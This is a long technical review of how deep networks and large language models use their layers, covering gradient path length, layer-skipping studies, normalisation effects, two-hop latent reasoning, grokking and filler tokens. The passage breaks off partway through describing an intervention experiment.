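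The early steps are harder to train because the 7 that the first block writes helps only if the later blocks use it correctly. A gradient path that skips those blocks carries no information about how they use it. Unless the first block has another training signal, the useful gradient must pass through all four later blocks. Short gradient paths are therefore an obstacle when a network has to learn several steps together from the final answer alone. They are much better evidence for the third premise of the original argument than for the claim that a trained network computes a shallow function.

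Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, restated Veit and colleagues' inference as a claim about co-adaptation, meaning that layers learn to work together. If gradient terms containing many block Jacobians are negligible, small groups of blocks can still adjust to each other during training, but large groups can't. They used "effective depth" to mean the number of layers in the largest group whose joint contribution isn't negligible. This differs from the number of steps in the trained network's computation.

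They also showed that the reasoning applies to plain networks, which have no skip connections. Any layer's function is the sum of its function before training and the change that training has made. If all the changes are small, terms that combine many of them are smaller still, so training has made the layers adapt together only in small groups.

### A direct test of the trained function

To test whether networks with little co-adaptation compute something shallow, Philipp and colleagues trained four kinds of plain network on CIFAR-10, each with 51 layers of weights and a design in which gradients explode. They replaced a growing number of the lower layers with an approximation that leaves out any joint effect of three or more of those layers. If the trained network relied on long chains of changes in those layers, its error would rise sharply.

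Two of the four designs lost most of their depth without a significant increase in training error. One network, cut to 15 layers, did much better than two of the other designs at full depth. This is stronger evidence of shallow learning than short gradient paths alone, because it tests the trained function itself.

But these networks were poor classifiers, and Philipp and colleagues chose them to study bad behaviour. The two designs with the largest estimated effective depth came fairly close to the full 51 layers. The study also found that residual networks have much smaller gradients and can avoid exploding gradients. Its results show that gradient descent can turn a deep network into a shallow function under bad conditions, but the outcome varies with the design.

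The estimated effective depth rose most sharply at the start of training. It changed little after the learning rate had been reduced several times, although the error kept falling. Philipp and colleagues suggest that layers learn to work together early on and then adjust more or less independently. A gradient measurement taken at the end of training could therefore miss this earlier coordination.

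### When small blocks make a shallow network

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, took up the problem that the path picture isn't exact for nonlinear outputs. They multiplied each block's function by a scale $\lambda$ and expanded the result for a smooth network in powers of $\lambda$:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda\sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

In their notation, $F_i$ is the function in block $i$ rather than its Jacobian, $F_j'$ is the derivative of $F_j$, and $z$ is the input to the first block. In the first sum, each block acts alone on $z$. In the second, blocks act in pairs, with a linear approximation to the later block applied to the earlier block's output. Higher terms involve larger groups of blocks and higher derivatives. Dherin and Munn regard this expansion as a mathematical basis for the ensemble view, with the ensemble's members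 forming a hierarchy of increasing complexity.

How shallow the network is then depends on the size of the higher terms. In the earlier example with $f_1(x)=x$, $f_2(x)=x^2$ and an input of 1, the second block contributes

$$\lambda(1+\lambda)^2 = \lambda + 2\lambda^2 + \lambda^3$$

The block acting on the original input alone accounts for 83% of this contribution when $\lambda=0.1$, but only a quarter when $\lambda=1$. The first-order part of an expansion into simple parts always looks shallow, but it approximates the network well only when the blocks make small changes.

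The number of terms at order $k$ grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose $k$ blocks from $n$. Dherin and Munn argue that this growth makes the outputs of unnormalised deep networks explode, and that scaling the blocks down can prevent it. In their experiments, a scale of $1/n$ let networks with thousands of layers train without normalisation, but they performed worse on test data than normalised networks. A scale of $1/\sqrt{n}$ closed much or all of that gap. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2025) found in a theoretical analysis, *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, that $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the only scale that gives non-trivial dynamics in very deep residual networks with standard random starting weights.

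Suppose that, before scaling, each block passes on the gradient at full strength. With a scale of $1/n$, the formula $np/(1+p)$ gives a mean path length of about one block at any depth. With $1/\sqrt{n}$, it gives about 9 blocks for a 100-block network and 99 for a 10,000-block one. Engineers can therefore keep the mean path short or let it grow with depth by setting one number before training. The better results with $1/\sqrt{n}$ may mean that longer paths are useful, but the larger scale also lets each block do more on its own.

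Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, found that weighting each path by its share of the gradient shortened the average path much less in smaller networks. They trained eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including residual networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers. The average length of all the forward paths, which they call "effective depth", was 10, 18 and 26 layers in these three networks. The weighting reduced that average by 12% to 17% across the three and a fourth design with parallel branches, compared with 60% in Veit and colleagues' network by the quarter-strength calculation.

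If the same simple formula applies, the blocks in these smaller networks passed on around three-quarters of the gradient instead of one-quarter. Their training may explain part of the difference, since the residual networks classified only 70% to 76% of the images correctly, while Veit and colleagues' network reached about 94%. Fischer and Pitts also found that accuracy correlated almost equally with the number of layers (0.94) and the average path length (0.93). They acknowledge that they can't tell from eight models which of the two matters more.

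### Comparing mixed depth with fixed depth

Short paths could make a residual network better at its task as well as easier to train. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, argue that Veit and colleagues considered only the effect on training. A plain layer generally can't compute the same function as a residual block of the same width, because it has to both transform the input and carry the original forward. They show that doubling the plain layer's width and adding a linear layer allows it to do both.

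A residual network can therefore compute a different set of functions than a plain network of the same size. Comparing the two fairly is difficult because plain networks are also harder to train. Researchers have tried to make them easier to train with better starting weights, modified activation functions and more powerful optimisers. In one attempt that Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand review, plain networks with 101 layers still trailed residual ones by more than a percentage point on ImageNet.

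Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand started with a trained network instead of training the two designs from scratch. They used a penalty to encourage some of its nonlinear units to gradually become linear. A linear unit doesn't add a nonlinear step, so the routes through it become shorter. In one version, each channel (a group of units that detect the same feature) could change separately, so some routes through a layer became shorter while others kept their full depth, as in a residual network. In the other version, all the units in a layer changed together, so every route had the same depth.

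The networks with mixed depths consistently performed better. Both versions started from a trained network, so differences in how easily they train are unlikely to explain the result. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand conclude that a mixture of short and long paths may suit the structure of natural data. But changing channels separately also allows more choice in which nonlinear units are kept, which might explain some of the advantage.

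On this view, short paths are only part of what a residual network computes, and it can also use long paths when they help. Image classification is a poor test of how much long paths can help, because many images are easy to recognise from simple features.

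## Do large language models use their layers for successive steps?

Text is a better test of long paths than photographs are, because some text, such as a worked solution in mathematics, follows only from several earlier steps. Large language models also have many layers; Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part that processes every position in the text separately. Researchers have estimated the "effective depth" of such models in several ways, with conflicting results.

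### Removing layers

The simplest approach is to delete layers and see what the model can still do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed half of a model's layers without significantly affecting its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance on mathematics did fall, both in that study and in others that skipped or swapped layers.

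Deleting layers can destroy a rare but deep computation and still leave a good average score. Suppose one token in a hundred needs many dependent steps, and deleting layers raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats and leaves the others unchanged. The model then gives the right token a twentieth of its former probability in those cases, but the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats and perplexity by about 3%.

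Mathematics may be an exception because it uses more depth or because its answers are longer. Suppose deleting a layer lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 99%. Accuracy on one-token multiple-choice answers would fall by less than one percentage point, but the success rate on 200-token solutions in which every token must be right would fall from 82% to 13%. As with the blocks deleted from vision networks, the fact that a model still works without a layer doesn't show that its layers work in parallel.

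### What the late layers do

Csordás and colleagues examined the models' internal workings. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, using only ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3 series.

They began by comparing the size of what each layer adds with the size of the residual stream it adds to:

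$$\frac{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the additions also changed near the middle. Many earlier layers partly erased what the stream contained, while later layers mostly strengthened it.

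A small addition can still be important, so Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers:

1. They ran a prompt normally and recorded what every layer added.
2. They ran it again without layer $s$.
3. For each later layer, they measured how much its addition had changed, relative to its original size, and kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts.

Using the largest change partly answers the objection that averages can hide rare computations, although ten problems may not contain many of them. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. But skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers were therefore important to the current prediction, but mostly did not build on one another.

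In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They infer that the late layers don't compute intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

The transformer's design accounts for part of this decline. Information from layer 70 can reach a later token only through attention in the ten layers above it, while information from layer 10 can use any of the seventy layers above it. Influence on later tokens would therefore tend to fall towards the top layers whatever the layers computed, but it would not drop so abruptly at the middle.

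The logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into word predictions, gave similar results. From about the middle of the model onward, these predictions moved steadily closer to the final one.

Qwen 3 32B did not fit the pattern. Its early layers seemed to work independently of each other. From around layer 40, the model began to combine information from earlier text, and a single layer gathered most of it. Csordás and colleagues describe this model as using all its layers.

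### Harder problems and longer chains

If a model solved problems by successive steps inside one pass, harder problems should make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The experiment used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. It also used questions from MQuAKE, which require a model to combine several facts, with 20 questions for each number of facts, or "hops". The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

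They also replaced the residual stream at a single token with an uninformative average, to find out how many layers into the model that token still mattered. If a model worked through a calculation from left to right, the last number should matter until a later layer than the first. In Llama, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model. The Qwen 3 models used more layers, but the last number didn't matter for longer than the first in those models either.

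These results are evidence against a computation that spreads up through the whole stack of layers, but a short chain of steps could easily go undetected. Suppose that in an 80-layer model the first 40 layers each have an effect of 1 and the rest have an effect of 0.1. The depth score is 24.1. If a harder question needs two extra lookups that raise the effect of layers 41 to 44 to 1, the score rises only to 25.5, which might be too small a change to detect with 20 varied problems. Harder problems in MATH also usually have longer written solutions, so the extra steps may appear in the text rather than in the layers.

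### Model size and long chains of thought

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model passes from building features to refining them, and located that layer in three ways:

- the layer at which additions switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it
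- the layer at which the difference between the logit lens's predictions and the final ones falls below half its maximum
- the layer at which the top five predictions first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

They also compared each base model with a version trained to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek made these versions by training the Qwen models to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model. The table gives the results on GSM8K, with the base model's layer before the slash and the reasoning version's after it.

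| Parameters | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Half of maximum difference | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 / 16 | 22 / 1 | 23 / 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 11 / 16 | 23 / 24 | 24 / 25 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 30 / 30 | 40 / 39 | 45 / 44 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 / 42 | 57 / 55 | 59 / 58 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant share of total depth as models grow, and that training on long chains of thought doesn't increase it. They attribute the reasoning models' better results to reasoning over longer text. They also found little difference in effective depth between ordinary language questions, GSM8K and problems from a high-school mathematics contest.

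The measures are rough, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. By one of them, the transition in the smallest reasoning model is at layer 1, and for the 32-billion-parameter base model the three estimates range from layer 46 to layer 59. By the first measure, the base models' share on GSM8K varies from 43% to 73%, so it is only loosely stable.

Because the transition comes at a constant share of the layers, more layers precede it in deeper models. The number rose from 16 in the smallest base model to 46 in the largest. If training could coordinate only a fixed number of steps, adding layers shouldn't move the transition.

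### Looking at one word at a time

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that different words need different numbers of layers. They studied four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English made up more than three-quarters of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned almost 80% of these early guesses. Punctuation and words such as "the" settled in earlier layers than nouns and verbs.

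On multiple-choice questions, the models raised the permitted answers, such as A to D, to the top of the ranking in the first half of their layers and chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues checked this by copying a model's internal state from a sentiment question, whose answers were "positive" and "negative", into its run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a late one.

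This is direct evidence that the stages happen in order, but it shows a chain of only two stages. A word can also take many layers to settle because the model needs several pieces of information that don't depend on each other.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of the chain by giving models short stories about family relations and asking how two of the people were related. A two-hop story might state that Ann has a son, Ben, and that Ben has a sister, Cara. Cara is therefore Ann's daughter. The stories had two to ten hops, with 100 stories for each length. The answer was always one token, so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps.

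In several of the larger models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and copied internal states between the two versions to trace where information about that relation had travelled. With longer stories, models generally began passing information between positions at an earlier layer, and so used more layers for it overall.

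Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. The new evidence is still modest, because the copying tests used at most 30 stories per setting and ten hops don't require ten dependent steps. Adding a brother or sister to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. A model could also combine neighbouring relations in parallel, as in the shortcut for the pointer task, and finish in about four rounds.

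### Do deeper models compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues next asked whether a deeper model does different work from a shallower one or the same work in smaller steps. They took Qwen 2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers and, for every pair of layers, trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's residual stream from the shallower model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the shallower model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the deeper one. They interpret this as a sign that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. They tested only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The method could also miss a new computation that affected only a small part of the residual stream, because the map's error would barely change.

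The same paper reports evidence that the extra layers are useful. Among 132 open base models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones generally scored higher, and depth remained a highly significant predictor after the researchers accounted for the width of the residual stream and of the feed-forward parts. But they didn't account for the amount of training data, and developers may train deeper models on more of it.

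Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest how extra layers could help without taking new steps. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from an earlier study of model size and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the layers roughly halves it. The squared error of an average of $n$ independent estimates falls in the same way, to $1/n$ of a single estimate's.

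Liu and colleagues also measured the angle through which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia models, most middle layers turned it by similar small angles, which were smaller in models with more layers. Successive layers' additions pointed in largely unrelated directions. They conclude that most layers act like members of an ensemble whose errors partly cancel, rather than assembling a result in stages.

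This fits ordinary text, but it doesn't rule out serial computation on a small share of tokens, because the loss and the typical angle are both averages. Serial steps can also produce additions in unrelated directions. The five-block pointer-following network wrote each slot number into an unused part of the residual stream, so its successive additions would also point in unrelated directions, even though each step depended on the previous one.

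### Training on problems that need more steps

A model's design or its training objective might keep it from using its depth. To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems. In one version, the loss covered both the question and the answer, while in the other it covered only the answer, so the model didn't have to predict the numbers in the question, which are unpredictable.

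They report that all the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained Llama models. The effect was weakest in a standard transformer trained to predict both questions and answers, which made little use of the second half of its layers. A transformer of the same design trained to predict only the answers used many more layers, and its accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems was 48%, compared with 41%. The effect was stronger in a looped network.

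This may be the paper's most important result for the argument about gradient descent, because the same training method produced shallower or deeper processing depending on the task. But it rests on four examples that the researchers examined by eye.

Training an existing model further had less effect. Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 updates. Its late layers appeared more important afterwards, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer.

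Curth and colleagues had more success with older, smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which they trained on 1,000 family stories. When training changed every parameter, answers to longer stories became readable in later layers, and the models used much more of their depth to combine relations. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those they were trained on. When training changed only the attention parts, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories well, but showed less sign of adapting their depth.

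Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model needs some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens. The remaining layers may be too few for a long chain of steps, even if gradient descent could train one.

### Why late layers change so little

The leading explanation for weak late layers concerns normalisation, a step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. In the usual design, called pre-layer normalisation, each part of a transformer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original:

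$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l))$$

Each layer's normalised input is about the same size, so the layers' outputs start out similar in size too, but the residual stream they are added to grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. The tenth layer's addition is then a third as long as the stream it joins, and the eightieth's is about a ninth as long.

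A late layer could compensate by producing larger outputs. But Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, which most training includes, discourages this by pushing parameters towards zero.

The same growth affects the gradient. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so when the stream is large, a small change in it produces an even smaller change in the layer's output, and the Jacobian of the whole block approaches the identity matrix. The error signal passes back through the late layers at nearly full strength, but almost all of it travels along the skip connections. These layers have little effect even though the gradient hasn't vanished.

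How much this matters depends on how fast the stream grows. Suppose the share of the gradient passing through each block's function starts near 1 and falls as the stream grows. If the stream's length grows as $\sqrt{l}$, the formula for path lengths in residual networks gives a mean path length of about 13 blocks in an 80-block network and 30 in a 320-block one. If the stream's length instead grows by a ninth at every block, the mean path length never exceeds about six blocks, however deep the network is.

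*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) blames pre-layer normalisation for the weakness of nearly half the layers in popular models, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. An early version said that the stream's variance, which is related to its squared length, grows exponentially. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, describes the growth as slower than exponential. Slower growth is a milder problem because extra layers can keep lengthening the paths.

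### Testing the explanation

Muhtar and colleagues trained models of the same width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. As depth increased, the variance of the residual stream grew and the blocks' Jacobians moved closer to the identity, as the explanation predicts. To measure each layer's usefulness, they replaced it with its best linear approximation and counted it as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%.

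| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers therefore produced only six more effective ones. The exact counts are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives the effective share in the 12-layer model as 75% rather than 100%. The threshold is also high. In the 32-layer model, a 10% rise in the usual loss would raise perplexity from 13.5 to about 17.5. A layer just below that threshold could count as ineffective even though its effect was far larger than the whole improvement from 12 layers to 32.

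Muhtar and colleagues then studied several features that make a network's connections sparser, including stronger weight decay and designs that activate only some of the parameters for each token. Greater sparsity went with lower variance and a larger number of effective layers. A 32-layer model that combined several of these features scored 4.6 percentage points higher on standard tests than an ordinary one. These features change much besides variance, so the comparison doesn't show whether lower variance caused the improvement.

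Sun and colleagues' remedy multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, which limits the growth of the residual stream. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with this remedy got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each depth. Models with ordinary pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Limiting the stream's growth is evidently not enough to make very deep models work well, and late layers in the ordinary design can still reduce the loss.

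The training procedure, like normalisation, affects how models use their layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examines models that start shallow and gain layers during training. At 1.7 billion parameters, they had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE than a model trained at full depth from the start.

### Changing the residual connections

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, altered the running sum itself by letting a network learn how strongly each layer draws on the output of every earlier layer, with the weights for each layer adding up to 1. They trained Llama-style models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and the learned connections lowered perplexity at every size. In ordinary training of the largest model, perplexity fell from 16.64 to 15.41, with less than 1% extra computing time. With a memory-saving training method, it fell by only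 0.10 at that size.

Zhang and colleagues present this as better use of depth, but the learned connections show later layers drawing especially heavily on the outputs of the first two layers. If layer 20 reads mainly from layers 1 and 2, it may do more useful work than before but depend on a shorter chain of steps. The paper's theory explains faster training rather than deeper computation, because it concerns linear networks, in which any number of layers can compute only what one layer could.

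The developers of the Kimi language models proposed a more flexible design called attention residuals. As *Depth Memory* (2026) explains it, each layer receives a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum:

$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}=1$$

Here $v_0$ is the representation of the input token and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ depend on what those outputs contain, so they can differ from one token to the next. Layer 80 can give nearly all its weight to the output of layer 79, which an ordinary residual stream would dilute with everything added before. It can also give nearly all its weight to the original input and little to the layers in between.

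Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so one version groups layers and keeps only one sum for each group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version, with four transformer layers in each group.

The pretrained models in the studies by Csordás, Hu, Gupta and Curth all date from 2025 or earlier and add up their layers' outputs in the ordinary way. Testing a model with attention residuals on the family stories would help show whether its late layers continue a chain of steps or just receive the early layers' outputs more clearly.

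## How many reasoning steps can a network take in one pass?

Measurements of layer use show which layers a model relies on, but they only indirectly indicate how many steps it takes. A more direct test is to ask a question that requires a known number of dependent steps and make the model answer immediately. Since the model can't write down intermediate results, it has to work through the steps internally to answer correctly, unless the question has a shortcut.

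### The two-hop test

The usual test question, such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", has two steps, or hops. The first leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity. The question doesn't name him, but a model that reasons in steps must identify him before it can look up his wife.

Models often answer a two-step question incorrectly even when they can recall both of the facts it requires. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as persistent, although success varies between subject areas.

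A correct answer may not involve two hops either. A model might guess a famous name, or "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" might have appeared together so often in its training data that it goes straight from one to the other. To filter out such cases, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, also gave each model the shortened prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of *Imagine* is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the question for that model. Between 70,000 and 75,000 of their 82,020 questions remained for each model.

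These filters can miss cases where the model memorised the answer to the full question. A stricter control excludes questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in the training text. Researchers can also invent facts that no earlier text contains.

### A second hop that starts too late

In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models often identified the bridge entity internally (the first hop), but the evidence that they then used it (the second hop) was weaker.

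Biran and colleagues then traced both hops in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They copied an internal state from the two-hop question into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented, and checked whether the description named the bridge or the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first became readable at about layer 9 on average and the answer at about layer 14 when the model answered correctly. When it failed despite answering each hop correctly on its own, the averages were layers 12 and 17.

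A transformer stores much of its factual knowledge in particular layers. If the first hop finishes late, the layers that remain may not hold the fact needed for the second. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a procedure they called back-patching:

1. They ran a question that the model had answered wrongly and recorded the internal state at one layer.
2. They ran it again and inserted that state at an earlier layer, in the same position in the text.
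3. They let the pass continue, so that the state went through some of the layers a second time.

At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. In many of these cases, therefore, the models had the necessary knowledge but couldn't reach it in the right order. These percentages are upper limits on what the method could achieve in practice, because the experimenters counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs.

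Other evidence casts doubt on whether the first hop always happens in earlier layers than the second. In Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could read the answer at the last token from about layer 31 on average, but the bridge at that token only from about layer 35. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the answer came first. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers, and describes cases where a model recalls the later fact directly. Some correct answers to two-hop questions may therefore involve fewer than two full lookups.

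### Combining facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a cleaner test with invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They made up 693 pairs of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on all the individual facts. For 450 of the pairs they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning. They then asked the two-hop question about the other 243.

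The models had learned the individual facts well, and they usually gave the right answer when they could write out the bridge. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on new pairs was no better than chance, even after 450 worked examples. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, loss was about the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways, but neither helped. First, they trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into its middle layers, so that the model could look them up in order. If order had been the only problem, even a random arrangement should have given about 50% accuracy. Second, they added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10.

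Llama did better in other conditions. It could combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it sometimes correctly named the language's creator or release year. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it succeeded on roughly a third of the questions for which it could probably recall both facts.

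This last result is strong evidence of two-step reasoning, because no text could have linked the fictional person to the final answer. It also rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier failures, that language models can't do two lookups in one pass.

### A second hop that forms after long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed gradient descent produce a two-hop procedure in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The training data described 2,000 made-up entities, each with 20 randomly chosen facts. It also included two-hop combinations of those facts, about seven times as many as the facts themselves in the main experiment.

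After 14,000 updates, the network got over 99% of its training data right, but no more than 9.2% of new combinations. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100%. This kind of improvement, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

To find out what had changed, they replaced the internal state that held the bridge at layer 5 with the state from a run with a different first relation. Early in training, the replacement rarely altered the final answer, but later it often did. The network had first memorised the combinations, then gradually formed a second lookup in its upper layers that used the bridge the lower layers had found.

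The amount of stored information probably explains the change. Memorising everything in the main experiment takes about 314,000 entries (40,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations). The two-step procedure needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries. Weight decay favours the more compact solution, even though the training error hardly differs between the two. Stronger weight decay did speed up the change, as this account predicts, and so did a larger share of combinations in the data. With 18 combinations per single fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

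Wang and colleagues also kept back 5% of the single facts, which the network learned on their own but never saw in a combination. It never learned to combine these facts with each other, even after two million updates, because training didn't reward storing a second copy of them in the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place. The network did learn to compare two entities by a property such as age, even when it had never compared their ages before. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

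This may explain the results that Balesni and colleagues found surprising. Their models, like Wang and colleagues' network, failed on facts that had appeared in training only in isolation. A real fact, such as who created Scala, may have served as the second step in some of the original training text, in which case the later layers could already hold a copy. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues deliberately trained the second facts into later layers. Their data also contained only one two-hop combination for every two single facts, a far lower ratio than Wang and colleagues used, and they trained for much less time after the models had learned the data.

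The grokking result supports both sides of the argument about gradient descent. Training assembled two parts that are useful only together, without any reward for the intermediate step. But it needed a great many examples of facts being combined, and the mechanism it produced worked only for facts that had appeared in those examples.

### Recent models answering at once

Newer models do better on real facts. In the forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models without written reasoning on questions that join facts in unlikely ways. One example is which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and very little text would mention the two together. Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of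 the three-hop ones, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. Every model he tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Gemini's three-hop score depended on filler tokens, which are meaningless text between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. According to Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, 300 counting tokens raised it from 18% to 34%. They found similar effects in models whose internal states they could examine:

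| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Two hops: look up a name, then find a letter in it | 61% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | The same | 69% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Look up two numbers and add them | 21% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | The same | 27% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | The same | 18% | 36% |

The effect isn't universal. A much larger 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gained a few points on the letter task but none on addition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at counting variables. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers improved its accuracy slightly, while lists of animals or colours reduced it to almost nothing. No filler worked as well as ordinary written reasoning.

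### Why dots help without adding depth

A filler dot contains no information about the problem, but the model still runs all its layers at that position. Attention lets those layers use the question and lets the final position use what they computed. Filler therefore allows more parallel computation, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because a result from layer 20 at one position can reach another position only at layer 21 or above. Written reasoning lengthens the chain because the model feeds each written word back in at layer 1.

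Brauer and colleagues' readings of DeepSeek V3 fit this account. One of their problems sets ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asks for 3da − 79. The direct method takes four operations in order, giving 102, 81, 243 and 164. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in earlier layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

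This is some of the best evidence for a chain of more than two steps in a single pass of a general language model. The readings alone don't prove that each value was computed from the previous one, so Brauer and colleagues also intervened. They took what the model had stored at the dots while working on one problem and copied it into another problem with the same arithmetic but a different value for da. If the model was using that stored value, its answer should shift towards the first problem's answer.

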